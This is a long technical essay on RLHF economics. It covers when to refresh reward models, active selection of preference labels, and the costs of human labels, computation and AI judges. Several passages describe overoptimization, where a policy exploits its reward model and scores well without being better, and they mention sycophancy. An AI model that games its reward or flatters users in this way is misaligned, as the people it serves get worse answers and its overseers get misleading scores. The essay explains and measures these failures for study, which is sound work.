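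Even continuous feedback can fail if the algorithm makes the wrong comparisons. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) study algorithms that update the reward model and the policy after every comparison. In one example with three answers, an existing algorithm keeps comparing the two poor answers and almost never samples the good one. With a probability of at least 16%, it stays far from the best policy for a number of comparisons that grows exponentially as the KL penalty shrinks. That number is about 11,000 when the largest possible reward is ten times the penalty coefficient. Li and Yan's own algorithm compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and they prove that it avoids this exponential delay.

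Language models only loosely meet the assumptions behind these proofs. Both papers assume that every choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula with one fixed reward function, but overseers disagree with one another and may change their standards during a project. For simplicity, Xiong and colleagues also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This rules out the mismatch in Ackermann and colleagues' argument, where no setting of the reward model can reproduce the overseer's choices. Li and Yan's guarantee covers a fixed list of answers with no prompts, and their bound grows with the square of the list's length. The bound is too large to be useful for a language model, which has some 10^45 possible ten-token replies.

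It is also not certain that repeated retraining converges. Wolf and colleagues describe conditions under which it would reach a stable reward model, one that further retraining would leave unchanged. One condition is that a small change in the reward model produces only a small change in the policy's responses. They note that PPO generally breaks this condition, since a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy. So theory gives a reason to expect that a few well-timed rounds can be enough, but the plateau after three rounds is an experimental result and may not hold for larger models or harder tasks.

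### What should trigger a refresh

The simplest trigger for a refresh is elapsed time, such as the weekly schedule that Anthropic and Meta adopted. It suits labelers who need their hours booked in advance, but it ignores how much the policy has changed. A weekly refresh may come too late during a fast run and waste labels during a slow one. The Atari experiments and the bandit calculation both suggest that a fixed schedule should have more frequent rounds early on, with longer gaps as training continues.

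Measured drift is a better trigger. The developer can compute the KL divergence from the last labeled policy during training without using any overseer time. The threshold is hard to choose, however. Policies in the AlpacaFarm experiments collapsed at about 200 nats, while Ziegler and colleagues set a limit of 10 for their story task. Much of the difference comes from length, since KL adds up over tokens. The AlpacaFarm responses had at most 256 tokens, so the collapse came at 0.8 nats per token or more, compared with a limit of about 0.4 for the stories. Reward-model size, the number of labels and the training method also affect the threshold, so a developer should set it from earlier runs of the same pipeline.

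Drift measures only how much the policy has changed. The reward model may still score the new responses correctly, as Agnihotri and Kapoor's did on mathematics problems, or it may fail after a small change. Overseers can check this directly by judging a small sample of new responses and seeing whether the reward model agrees.

At 70% agreement, a sample of 100 comparisons has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, which is too large to detect a modest decline. With about 340 comparisons, a fall of 5 points would be twice the standard error. Some decline is normal even with regular retraining, because choices get harder as responses improve, as they did in Anthropic's project. Having a second labeler judge the same pairs would help distinguish harder choices from an outdated reward model.

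Comparing the new policy with an older one is more informative. Suppose the reward model's scores imply that overseers should prefer the new policy's responses 73% of the time, but in 200 comparisons they prefer them only 60% of the time. The difference is about four standard errors, and it means that the policy is improving faster by the reward model's scores than by the overseers' judgement. This is the pattern of overoptimization, and it calls for a refresh whatever the KL divergence. The 200 comparisons would use only 0.3% of a budget of 60,000 labels, and the developer can add them to the next training set. In a project with 1,000 labels per round, they would use a fifth of each round's labels, so a small project has more reason to rely on drift.

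Shi and colleagues use a rule that needs no overseer. They stop training when fewer than 60% of the new policy's responses outscore the previous policy's. In a four-update test, the win rate was between 63% and 68% for the first three updates and fell to 57.7% in the fourth, when the AlpacaEval 2 result also dropped from 44.9% to 40.3%. The rule worked in that test, but the win rate comes from the reward model's scores. A policy that exploits the reward model would keep winning and never trigger the rule, so the rule can supplement a small sample of fresh judgements but cannot replace that sample.

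## Choosing which samples to label

A refresh schedule sets when overseers judge the policy's latest responses, but the developer also has to choose which responses they see. Developers usually choose at random. Some comparisons improve the reward model far more than others, so a developer who selects them well may need far fewer labels. Researchers call this selection active learning or active exploration.

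### Why labels differ in value

A comparison provides little information if its result is predictable. Li and Yan analyse an example with one poor answer and two good ones. Suppose the poor answer scores 0 on the Bradley–Terry scale and the good ones score 8 and 10. The answer that scores 8 would lose to the poor one about once in 3,000 comparisons, and the answer that scores 10 even less often. Overseers who compared each good answer only with the poor one would need thousands of labels to find out which good answer was better. If they compare the two good answers directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, so a handful of labels is usually enough.

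A comparison also provides little information if the two responses are equally good, because the overseer's choice is then close to random. A single reward model can't identify these pairs, because it predicts about 50% for them but may also predict about 50% for pairs unlike anything in its training data.

An ensemble of reward models, trained on the same labels from different random starting points, can distinguish a close call from a pair that the existing labels don't settle. The models make similar predictions where the labels settle the question, and their predictions spread out elsewhere. Suppose four models each give the first response in one pair a 50% chance of winning, while for another pair two models predict 90% and two predict 10%. The average is 50% for both pairs, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.16 for the second. A label on the second pair is much more useful, because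 either answer contradicts half of the models' predictions.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind build such an ensemble around a single language model with about nine billion parameters, which all the members share. The model processes each response once and passes its outputs to 100 pairs of small networks. One network in each pair keeps its random starting values, the other learns from the labels, and the pair's score is the sum of the two. On unfamiliar responses, the trained networks have not learned to cancel out the fixed ones, which helps keep the members' predictions different. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters. Researchers call this kind of model an epistemic neural network because it represents uncertainty from limited training data separately from randomness in the overseer's choices.

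For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. The algorithm sends the overseer the pair whose predicted result varies most across the 100 ensemble members. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, whereas the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.". A label on the second pair gives the reward model information about the right answer.

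### Four versions of the same training

Asghari and colleagues tested this method of choosing pairs against three simpler ones. Every version started from the same nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, before any RLHF. They used up to 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt. The overseer was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback.

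- **Offline RLHF** collects all the labels on the starting model's responses before policy training begins.
- **Periodic RLHF** stops after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. It trains a new reward model on all the labels so far, trains a new policy from the original starting point, and collects the next labels on that policy's responses.
- **Online RLHF** updates both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 labels. The overseer compares two responses chosen at random from the 16.
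- **Information-directed exploration** is online RLHF with the ensemble choosing the pair.

The researchers measured quality by win rate, the average probability that the simulated overseer would prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. At that point, the periodic version had not finished its first round.

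The tenfold saving in labels combines the effect of fresh labels with the effect of choosing them well. Asghari and colleagues plot all four versions, and online RLHF with random pairs already does much better than offline, but they state the saving only for the full method. Shorter periods also improved periodic RLHF but required much more computation. Seven complete rounds process four times as many batches as a single offline run on the same labels, because each round starts again from the beginning.

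The online versions depend on a small change to the reward signal. For a response Y compared with another response Y′, the policy learns from

signal = P(Y beats Y′) − 1/2 + ε

where P is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive constant that the researchers call an affirmative nudge. Without ε, a response with a 60% chance of winning gets +0.1 and its rival gets −0.1. With ε at 0.01, an illustrative value, they get +0.11 and −0.09.

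Without the nudge, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided the collapse, but both gave worse results than the nudge. The researchers don't explain why the nudge works. A plausible reason is that a negative signal makes a response less likely without indicating what should replace it, so some of the lost probability may go to text nobody would want. The nudge makes the total push slightly favour text the policy already generates.

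A penalty also keeps the policy near a running average of its own recent versions. This lets it move a long way in small steps, like the moving reference point that helped Ackermann and colleagues' policies. Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online version.

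### Samples and updates per label

In its published description, the online algorithm collects labels in batches of 64. For each batch, the policy generates 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, the overseer labels one pair per prompt, and the algorithm updates the reward model and then the policy. The policy then generates 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts, and the algorithm updates the policy again without new labels. Each batch therefore uses 2,048 scored samples and two policy updates, or 32 samples and about 0.03 updates per label.

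Most of the 32 samples serve only as candidates. The policy learns from at most four responses per prompt, including the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. If we count only these responses, the ratio falls to at most 8 samples per label.

The offline version uses far fewer samples per label. Its policy generates one pair of responses per prompt for each update, and the checkpoint numbering implies one policy update per batch of labels. The policy batch size is not given, but the description suggests that it is also 64 prompts, which would make 128 samples per 64 labels.

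| | Offline, 200,000 labels | Information-directed, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Policy samples scored | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Samples per label | 2 | 32 |
| Policy updates | 3,125 | 625 |
| Updates per label | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| Refresh interval | The whole run | 2,048 samples |

The researchers may have evaluated an offline policy with fewer updates than the table lists, because they saved a checkpoint every 160 updates and kept the best one.

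The new algorithm therefore replaces 180,000 labels with about 240,000 extra policy samples, which saves money if a label costs more than generating and scoring one or two responses. The comparison does not isolate the value of fresh labels, because the online policy also gets 16 times as many samples per label and trains on the extremes of each set of 16. The researchers developed each version through trial and error, so they may have found that extra samples did not help the offline version, but they don't report such a test.

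The high ratio did not cause overoptimization, at least as judged by the simulated overseer. A ratio of 32 is close to that of Ziegler and colleagues' summarization runs, but here the reward model scores at most 2,048 samples before it learns from new labels.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that with 1 million labels their algorithm would match offline RLHF trained on 1 billion, a gain of 1,000 times. They get this figure by fitting a curve to the win rates of each method:

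w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the curve passes through 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Each tenfold increase in labels divides the share of losses by 10^b.

Let a₀ and b₀ be the offline values and a₁ and b₁ the values for the new algorithm. Offline RLHF with m labels matches the new algorithm with n labels when the two curves give the same win rate, which happens when

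(m/a₀)^(−b₀) = (n/a₁)^(−b₁)

Solving for m and dividing by n gives the gain:

gain(n) = m/n = C · n^(b₁/b₀ − 1), where C = a₀ / a₁^(b₁/b₀)

If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every budget. If the new algorithm has the larger exponent, the gain grows without limit. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, a 100-fold rise in the gain has to come from 50 times as many labels:

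100 = 50^(b₁/b₀ − 1)

The exponent on the right is log 100 / log 50, or 1.18, so b₁ is about 2.2 times b₀. The projection therefore assumes that whenever the new algorithm gets 10 times as many labels, offline RLHF needs about 150 times as many to match it. The gain depends heavily on the ratio b₁/b₀, as the table shows for a fixed tenfold gain at 20,000 labels.

| Ratio of exponents, b₁/b₀ | Gain at 1 million labels | Offline labels needed to match |
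|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 million |
| 1.5 | about 70 | 70 million |
| 2 | 500 | 500 million |
| 2.18 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 2.5 | about 3,500 | 3.5 billion |

A 15% error in the ratio of exponents would cut the gain by more than two-thirds. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest budget in the training pool, and nobody is likely to collect the billion offline labels needed to check it.

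The formula cannot be exactly right. With no labels, the policy is the starting model and should win half its comparisons against itself, but the formula gives a win rate that falls without limit as n approaches zero. The formula also implies that the win rate eventually approaches 100%. For some prompts, such as the request to classify a comment in one word, the starting model may already give the best possible answer, and the trained policy could then win no more than about half of those comparisons. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, the win rate could not exceed about 95%. Both curves would flatten below 100%, and exponents fitted to their early parts would not describe their later parts.

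Even if the projection were exact, a thousandfold saving in labels might mean only a modest difference in quality. Suppose, for illustration, that both methods have a win rate of 80% where they match, at 20,000 and 200,000 labels, and that b₀ is 0.1. With 1 million labels each, the new algorithm would reach about 91% and offline RLHF about 83%. Offline RLHF improves so slowly that it would need a billion labels to close that gap. The measured tenfold gain is good evidence within the simulation, but the thousandfold figure assumes that two fitted curves continue unchanged.

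### Other experiments with active selection

Earlier experiments mostly found smaller savings. Asghari and colleagues put these at two to five times and note that the experiments covered a much narrower range of prompts.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used an ensemble of only 10 small networks and never updated the policy, Gemini Nano. The policy wrote 100 candidate responses per prompt, and the trained reward model picked the best. The paper's best method needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the results of 30,000 randomly chosen ones.

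That method, double Thompson sampling, draws one member of the ensemble at random and takes the response it scores highest, then draws members until one scores a different response highest, so both responses have some chance of being the best. The 2026 algorithm's rule, choosing the pair with the most varied predictions, did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used labels to measure exactly how bad the poor responses were. The rule may work better in the newer algorithm because the policy improves during training, so fewer of its 16 candidates are poor. All the methods' win rates also levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of their small reward networks.

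Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a set of comparisons from the responses of 30 open models, with a large language model as the overseer. Pairs with a large predicted gap in quality produced better policies and reward models than pairs chosen for uncertainty or by double Thompson sampling. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from fixed selection rules with as little as one-sixth of the labels. Large gaps may have been so useful because the candidates came from models of very different strengths and not from the policy in training.

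Developers can also save labels by choosing which prompts to send to the overseer. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) have each member of an ensemble vote for the best of 20 responses. The overseer labels the prompt if the votes are widely split, and the ensemble labels it if the members mostly agree. The cut-off adjusts to each batch, and the algorithm drops pairs that the members consider close to even. The ensemble's labels train only the policy, because training the ensemble on them would reinforce its mistakes. The method stayed ahead of three other online methods with up to 30,000 overseer labels, on models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Its lead was large over online DPO, which compares two random responses, and smaller over the strongest rival, which also uses an ensemble. Singhal and colleagues did not test it against Google DeepMind's algorithm.

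In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that active selection did not reliably raise the win rate above that of random pairs, and that each cycle of labeling and training took about 20 times as long. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, using overseers that ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. The one clear benefit of active selection was stability. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B trained on random pairs lost an average of 10 to 12 percentage points on standard capability tests, mostly because a few runs collapsed, while active selection kept its scores almost unchanged.

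These results don't directly contradict the Google DeepMind ones, because the selection methods differ greatly. Oh and colleagues used no ensemble. They chose the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs whose scores, as implied by the policy itself, differed most. A policy can be unsure what to write even when the better response is obvious, so this measure may miss the most useful comparisons. Their random pairs also came from the current policy, as in online RLHF. Their result fits the view that fresh labels provide much of the benefit, and that choosing among them helps only when the measure of uncertainty is good.

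Theory also suggests that the saving will vary by task. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a limit on the number of labels needed that depends on how difficult the particular problem is, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. A saving measured on one set of prompts may therefore not carry over to another.

### Tests with people

In all of these experiments on language models, the overseer was another model. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the Google DeepMind result or a test of it with human labelers. Asghari and colleagues say they did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results, and their prompts come from an internal collection.

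The simulation favours the algorithm in some ways. The simulated overseer follows the same Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes. Like the gold reward models in earlier experiments, it also supplies both the labels and the final measure of quality. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a similar simulator that gave the same answer twice to the same question only about 62% of the time, so such a simulator is noisy, but it lacks the shifting standards of real labellers.

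*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing queries purely for their information can produce comparisons that people find hard to judge. In another of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the question is why the US government restricted gold ownership in 1933. The pair with the lowest variance consists of two nearly identical sentences, while the pair with the highest variance contains two long explanations that reach the same conclusion by different arguments. A careful labeler would have to check both explanations against the article. If such pairs took twice as long to judge as random ones, a tenfold reduction in labels would reduce labeler hours only fivefold.

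Small batches can also make label collection slow. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 cycles, and each cycle has to wait for the overseers. The run would last 13 days if labelers returned a batch every hour around the clock, and six years if a vendor delivered one batch a week. A developer could use larger batches, but the ensemble would then choose many pairs before learning from any of them, and some of those pairs would probably be redundant.

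Simulated experiments understate the number of labels that tuning would require. With real labelers, every trial of a different learning rate or nudge would need new labels, because the labels depend on the policy, while offline labels can be reused in any number of trials. Ten trials of 20,000 labels each would use as many labels as the offline method needed. The reduction in labels would be much more convincing if the same settings worked on new models and new prompts without further tuning.

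### More samples or more labels

Asghari and colleagues present their result as an answer to *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), which they describe as finding only insignificant gains even with substantially more preference data. The experiments behind that finding mostly varied something other than the amount of preference data.

Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts against a fixed reward model. The reward score kept rising, but performance on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. The run added policy samples but no labels, so it shows diminishing returns from a higher amortization ratio.

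They also varied the number of responses per prompt from 1 to 16 while keeping the number of policy updates the same. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 4 responses. Results on a test of general helpfulness in Chinese dropped significantly with 16. Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. On reasoning tests, a policy with 9 billion parameters gained 4.4% on average, and one with 200 billion gained 1.9%.

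Extra training data for the reward model, however, kept helping. The researchers trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with 40 solutions each, then used the models to pick the best of several answers. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of questions, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones. The labels only marked mathematics solutions as right or wrong, so the result may not hold for matters of taste. Still, it agrees with the Google DeepMind experiments, in which more labels kept improving every version.

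Adding prompts can make policy training worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that raising the share of newly selected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered performance, and concluded that good training prompts are scarce. A developer choosing between more policy samples and more labels should usually stop adding samples once the test results level off, even if the reward model's score is still climbing.

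### Pre-training a reward model without labels

Another way to save labels is to train the reward model on other data before it sees any. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called POLAR. The researchers collect responses from many different language models. The reward model sees a reference response and two others, one from the same model as the reference and one from a different model, and learns to give the higher score to the one from the same model. This requires no overseer, because the researchers know which model wrote each response.

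This teaches the reward model to detect differences between responses, but not which differences people care about. That comes from a short second stage, in which human annotators rank three responses to each prompt and the reward model learns to score the second-best response above the worst, with the best one as the reference. The labels only have to adapt an ability the reward model already has, much as fine-tuning adapts a pre-trained language model.

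A 7-billion-parameter POLAR model was on average 5.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting preferences than a conventional reward model about ten times its size. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy with POLAR raised its average score on 20 tests from 47.4% to 56.3%.

However, POLAR shifts part of the overseer's work to providing reference answers. It scores a response by its similarity to a reference, so every prompt used in policy training needs a good reference answer, from a person or a stronger model. That reference gives POLAR information that an ordinary reward model doesn't have, which may explain part of its lead. The references also complicate the amortization ratio. If a policy trains on 100,000 prompts and people write all the references, a count of labels would leave out 100,000 pieces of human writing. If a stronger model writes them, the human work almost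 disappears, but the policy then learns to imitate that model, and its quality depends on how good that model's answers are.

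## How the price of a label sets the ratio

Most methods that save labels use more of something else. Google DeepMind's algorithm replaced 180,000 labels with about 240,000 extra policy samples, and POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt the policy trains on. Whether a developer gains from the exchange depends on how much a label costs compared with the associated computation and staff time.

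### A simple cost model

A developer pays for labels, policy samples and rounds:

total cost = p·N + s·M + F·R

Here p is the price of one label, N is the number of labels, M is the number of policy samples and R is the number of rounds. The price of one sample, s, covers generating it, scoring it and updating the policy on it. F is the fixed cost of a round, which doesn't depend on the number of labels and includes retraining and testing the reward model and briefing the labelers.

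The spending is meant to reduce the policy's error, the gap between its quality and the best it could reach. A simple version has one part that falls with more labels and one that grows with drift since the last refresh:

error = k/√N + g·M/R

M/R is the refresh interval in samples. The constant k reflects how noisy the labels are, and g is the quality lost per sample of drift. Treating this loss as linear simplifies the overoptimization curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

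Suppose the developer would pay v dollars to remove one unit of error. One more label removes about k/(2·N^1.5), so it is worth buying as long as v times that amount exceeds p. One more round removes about g·M/R², so it is worth running as long as v times that amount exceeds F. Setting each pair equal gives

best number of labels = (v·k / 2p)^(2/3)

best number of rounds = √(v·g·M / F)

best refresh interval = √(F·M / (v·g))

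Extra samples reduce neither part of the error, so the developer has to choose M separately. The policy needs samples to learn, but the benefit of adding more levels off, as it did in Hou and colleagues' runs. A developer who pays more per sample will stop adding them earlier.

| Change | Labels | Rounds | Samples per label | Refresh interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label price rises 8 times | A quarter as many | Same | 4 times higher | Same |
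| Fixed cost of a round rises 4 times | Same | Half as many | Same | Twice as long |
| Dearer samples lead the developer to use a quarter as many | Same | Half as many | A quarter as high | Half as long |

The price of a label therefore sets the ratio, and the fixed cost of a round sets the refresh interval. Under a fixed budget, however, more expensive labels leave less money for rounds, so the refresh interval grows as well.

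The fixed cost helps explain why simulated experiments refresh much more often than real projects. A simulated overseer needs no briefing or booking, so Google DeepMind could update its reward model every 2,048 samples. A developer who books labelers by the week pays far more for each round.

The model treats old and new labels as equal, although the AlpacaFarm experiments suggest that new ones are more useful. It also has no term for mistakes that overseers make consistently, such as preferring summaries with copied sentences.

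### What developers pay for a label

Christiano and colleagues published an early comparison of the price of labels and the price of computation. For an Atari run, they rented a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card at about $700 a month, so training, which took about a day, cost $25. Their 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. By that estimate, a label cost 0.7 cents, about 580 times as much as the computation for one clip of the agent's play. They concluded that further savings in labels would bring diminishing returns, because computation already cost nearly as much as the labels. Their estimate assumes the minimum wage and leaves out platform fees and the researchers' own time.

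Comparing two chat replies takes longer than comparing two short clips. Lambert doesn't say how many comparisons the $500,000 contract in his example would buy, but current pay allows a rough estimate. The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour and simple tasks pay $12 to $25, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on AI trainers' pay from Dagens PS. Experts working through Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train AI models, average $111. Mercor has an interest in these figures, since it advertises the expert rates and compiled the industry average from job sites. Real pay may also be much lower than advertised, as the article cites workers on LinkedIn who reported earning as little as €3 an hour.

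Vendors also keep a share of what developers pay. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, 茄子 reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), citing The Information's account of a financial document. If other vendors keep a similar share, a developer pays about 1.5 times the labeler's wage. The table applies that markup and assumes five minutes per comparison.

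| Labeler | Pay per hour | Developer's cost per hour | Cost per comparison | Comparisons for $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, lowest rate | $12 | $18 | $1.50 | 333,000 |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | $46.50 | $3.88 | 129,000 |
| Average Mercor expert | $111 | $166.50 | $13.88 | 36,000 |

The estimate rises in proportion to the time per comparison, so expert reviews that take hours cost far more. It assumes that one person judges each pair once and that the developer discards nothing.

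Developers now buy other kinds of data at much higher prices. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (硅星人, 2026) cites Chinese industry insiders who said that a record of a user's behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a workplace task with every step recorded for about 10,000 yuan. Neither is a comparison label, and buyers may not pay the quoted prices, so these figures show where budgets are going more than what a label costs.

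### A worked example

In their summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues reported nearly all the quantities in the cost model. They used 64,832 comparisons, four generations of reward model, 1 million policy samples and about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for their larger model. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the reinforcement learning would cost about $15,400, or 1.5 cents per sample. At $3.88 each, the labels would cost about $251,000. Assuming a fixed cost of $5,000 per round, four rounds would add $20,000.

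Labels make up 88% of the budget of about $287,000, and one label costs as much as 250 policy samples. At these prices, halving the number of samples would save less than 3%.

Suppose 64,832 labels and four rounds were the best choice at these prices. The project's choice may well have been far from the best, but the assumption gives a starting point for working out how the ratio would change if only the label price changed.

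| Price per label | Best number of labels | Samples per label | Spending on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 122,000 | 8 | $183,000 |
| $3.88 | 64,832 | 15 | $251,000 |
| $13.88 | 27,700 | 36 | $384,000 |
| $100 | 7,400 | 135 | $742,000 |

When labels cost 67 times as much, the ratio is 16 times as high. The calculation treats every label as equally informative, but an expert's label should be less noisy than a beginner's. If less noise halved k, the best number of labels would fall by another 37% and the ratio would rise further.

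Changing the fixed cost of a round changes the refresh interval instead. If the developer cut that cost from $5,000 to $50 by automating retraining and testing, the best number of rounds would rise from 4 to 40, and the refresh interval would fall from 250,000 samples to 25,000.

### Spending on human data and on computation

In this example, labels cost 16 times as much as reinforcement learning. Industry-wide estimates differ on which costs more, mostly because they include different things.

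The most often cited estimate of labeling costs comes from Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. It compares the combined 2024 revenue of companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor with the published or estimated cost of training that year's leading models. Labeling revenue was about 3.1 times as high. But the compute figure covers only the final training runs, not the experiments before them, while the revenue figure includes everything the vendors sold.

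Zhu and Kang also compare computation and data costs for two models. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, cost $360 in computation, and they estimate that its 600 annotations cost about $60,000. For the reasoning model MiniMax-M1, they compare $500,000 of computation with $14 million for 140,000 training samples. They assume a price of $100 per annotation for both models, and for MiniMax-M1 they also assume that people labeled all the data. They point out that even at $10 per annotation, the data would cost more than the computation.

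Company accounts suggest instead that human data costs less than computation. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in 2025 operating expenses on computation and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Its spending on human data had to come out of the remaining $5.32 billion, which also covered salaries. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computation for training, research and internal use, by an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Over the same six months Mercor earned $614 million, about 91% of it from model developers, so all of them together paid it less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on that computation.

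Leaked forecasts suggest a similar balance at OpenAI. It expected to spend $500 million on training data in one year, falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The article relays another outlet's report and doesn't make clear which year the $500 million is for. OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and perhaps $19 billion in 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Depending on the year, $500 million of data would cost 3% to 6% as much as training.

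The highest projection is from willdepue, whose essay *A Stargate for Data* calls for data collection on the scale of the largest computing projects. He argues that spending across data vendors is already about $7 billion a year and will pass $100 billion by 2030, but he gives no source for the $7 billion. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the price of the labor that went into writing the text models train on. Developers seldom pay for that labor, so the estimate isn't part of any label budget.

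None of these totals separates labels for reward models from demonstrations, test questions and other human work. They are also little help in finding the best amortization ratio, which depends on the price of one more label and one more sample. If a developer spends ten times as much on computation as on people overall, labels can still be the largest cost in its RLHF stage.

### AI overseers and a ratio of one

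AI overseers made labels much cheaper. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a language model compare pairs of responses to harmful requests and choose the one that better followed a written principle. They trained the reward model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness. In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google estimated that, at the prices of the time, GPT-4 could label a pair of Reddit summaries for about 6 cents, against 67 cents for a commercial human service. The 6 cents covered judging each pair twice, with the order reversed, because AI judges can favour a response for its position.

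If a label costs 6 cents instead of $3.88, the best number of labels under the formula in the worked example rises from 64,832 to about 1.04 million, and the ratio falls from 15 to just under one. A developer who buys that many labels can skip the reward model and have the AI judge score every policy sample directly. Lee and colleagues later found that direct scoring did better than training a reward model on the same kind of AI labels.

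Direct scoring is the cheaper choice if the judge's price per sample, j, is low enough. It costs j·M, while a reward model trained on AI labels costs j·N plus the fixed cost of the rounds. If a judgement costs the same in both cases, direct scoring is cheaper when

j < F·R / (M − N)

In the worked example, with 64,832 AI labels, the threshold is $20,000 divided by about 935,000, or 2.1 cents per judgement. At 6 cents per judgement, direct scoring would cost $60,000 and the reward model about $24,000. At half a cent, direct scoring would cost $5,000 and the reward model just over $20,000.

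The developers of the leading models have not published what their judges cost during training, so any current price is an estimate. Suppose a judge reads 1,500 tokens per sample, including the prompt and its instructions, and writes 200 tokens of reasoning. At illustrative prices for a small commercial model of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, each judgement would cost a quarter of a cent. Scoring a million samples would cost $2,500, a sixth of the reinforcement learning bill in the worked example.

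A judge that generates no text costs even less. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's mathematics run, the reward model processed 25,600 solutions, or about 24 million tokens. At the same illustrative price, that would cost about $24.

Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. If the judge checks ten criteria in ten separate calls, a judgement costs 2.5 cents, which is above the threshold. A million such judgements cost more than the reinforcement learning. Checking all ten in a single call, with the same amount of reasoning for each, costs 1.15 cents, because the judge reads the response only once.

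Writing rubrics also costs money. If an expert charges $100 for one, and the policy answers the prompt eight times, as InstructGPT's policies did, the rubric adds $12.50 to the cost of every sample. With 1,000 answers per prompt it adds 10 cents, still several times the cost of the judge. The developer therefore has to choose how many samples to draw per rubric, and drawing many samples on few rubrics again stretches a small amount of human judgement too far.

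Overoptimization can still happen at a ratio of one. The judge sees every response, but it stays fixed while the policy changes. If it consistently prefers long or confident answers, the policy will learn to write them, just as it would with a frozen reward model. People therefore need to spot-check the judge as they would a reward model, and refreshing it means rewriting its instructions or replacing it.

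### Labels from users

A developer with a popular product can also get labels from its users, who rate responses for free. These labels are fresh because users rate the model they are talking to. But *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1% to 3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs up or down, and that those who do often hold extreme opinions.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 1% of them rated one response a week, OpenAI would receive 5 million ratings a week, more than Meta's labelers delivered for Llama 2 in all 14 weekly batches. When labels are this cheap and plentiful, their supply no longer limits the ratio.

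User ratings are also weaker evidence than a labeler's comparisons. A thumbs up applies to one response, so it doesn't show whether another response would have been better. Users follow no guidelines, and the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Lambert notes that researchers have asked whether someone else should judge it, because people may prefer replies that agree with the views in their own prompts.

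The fixed cost of an update limits how quickly a model can learn from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, or one every ten weeks on average. Each one went through automated tests, hands-on testing by experts, safety checks and a trial with a small group of users. In the cost model, the label price p is close to zero and the fixed cost F is large, so the ratio is low and the refresh interval is long.

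### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

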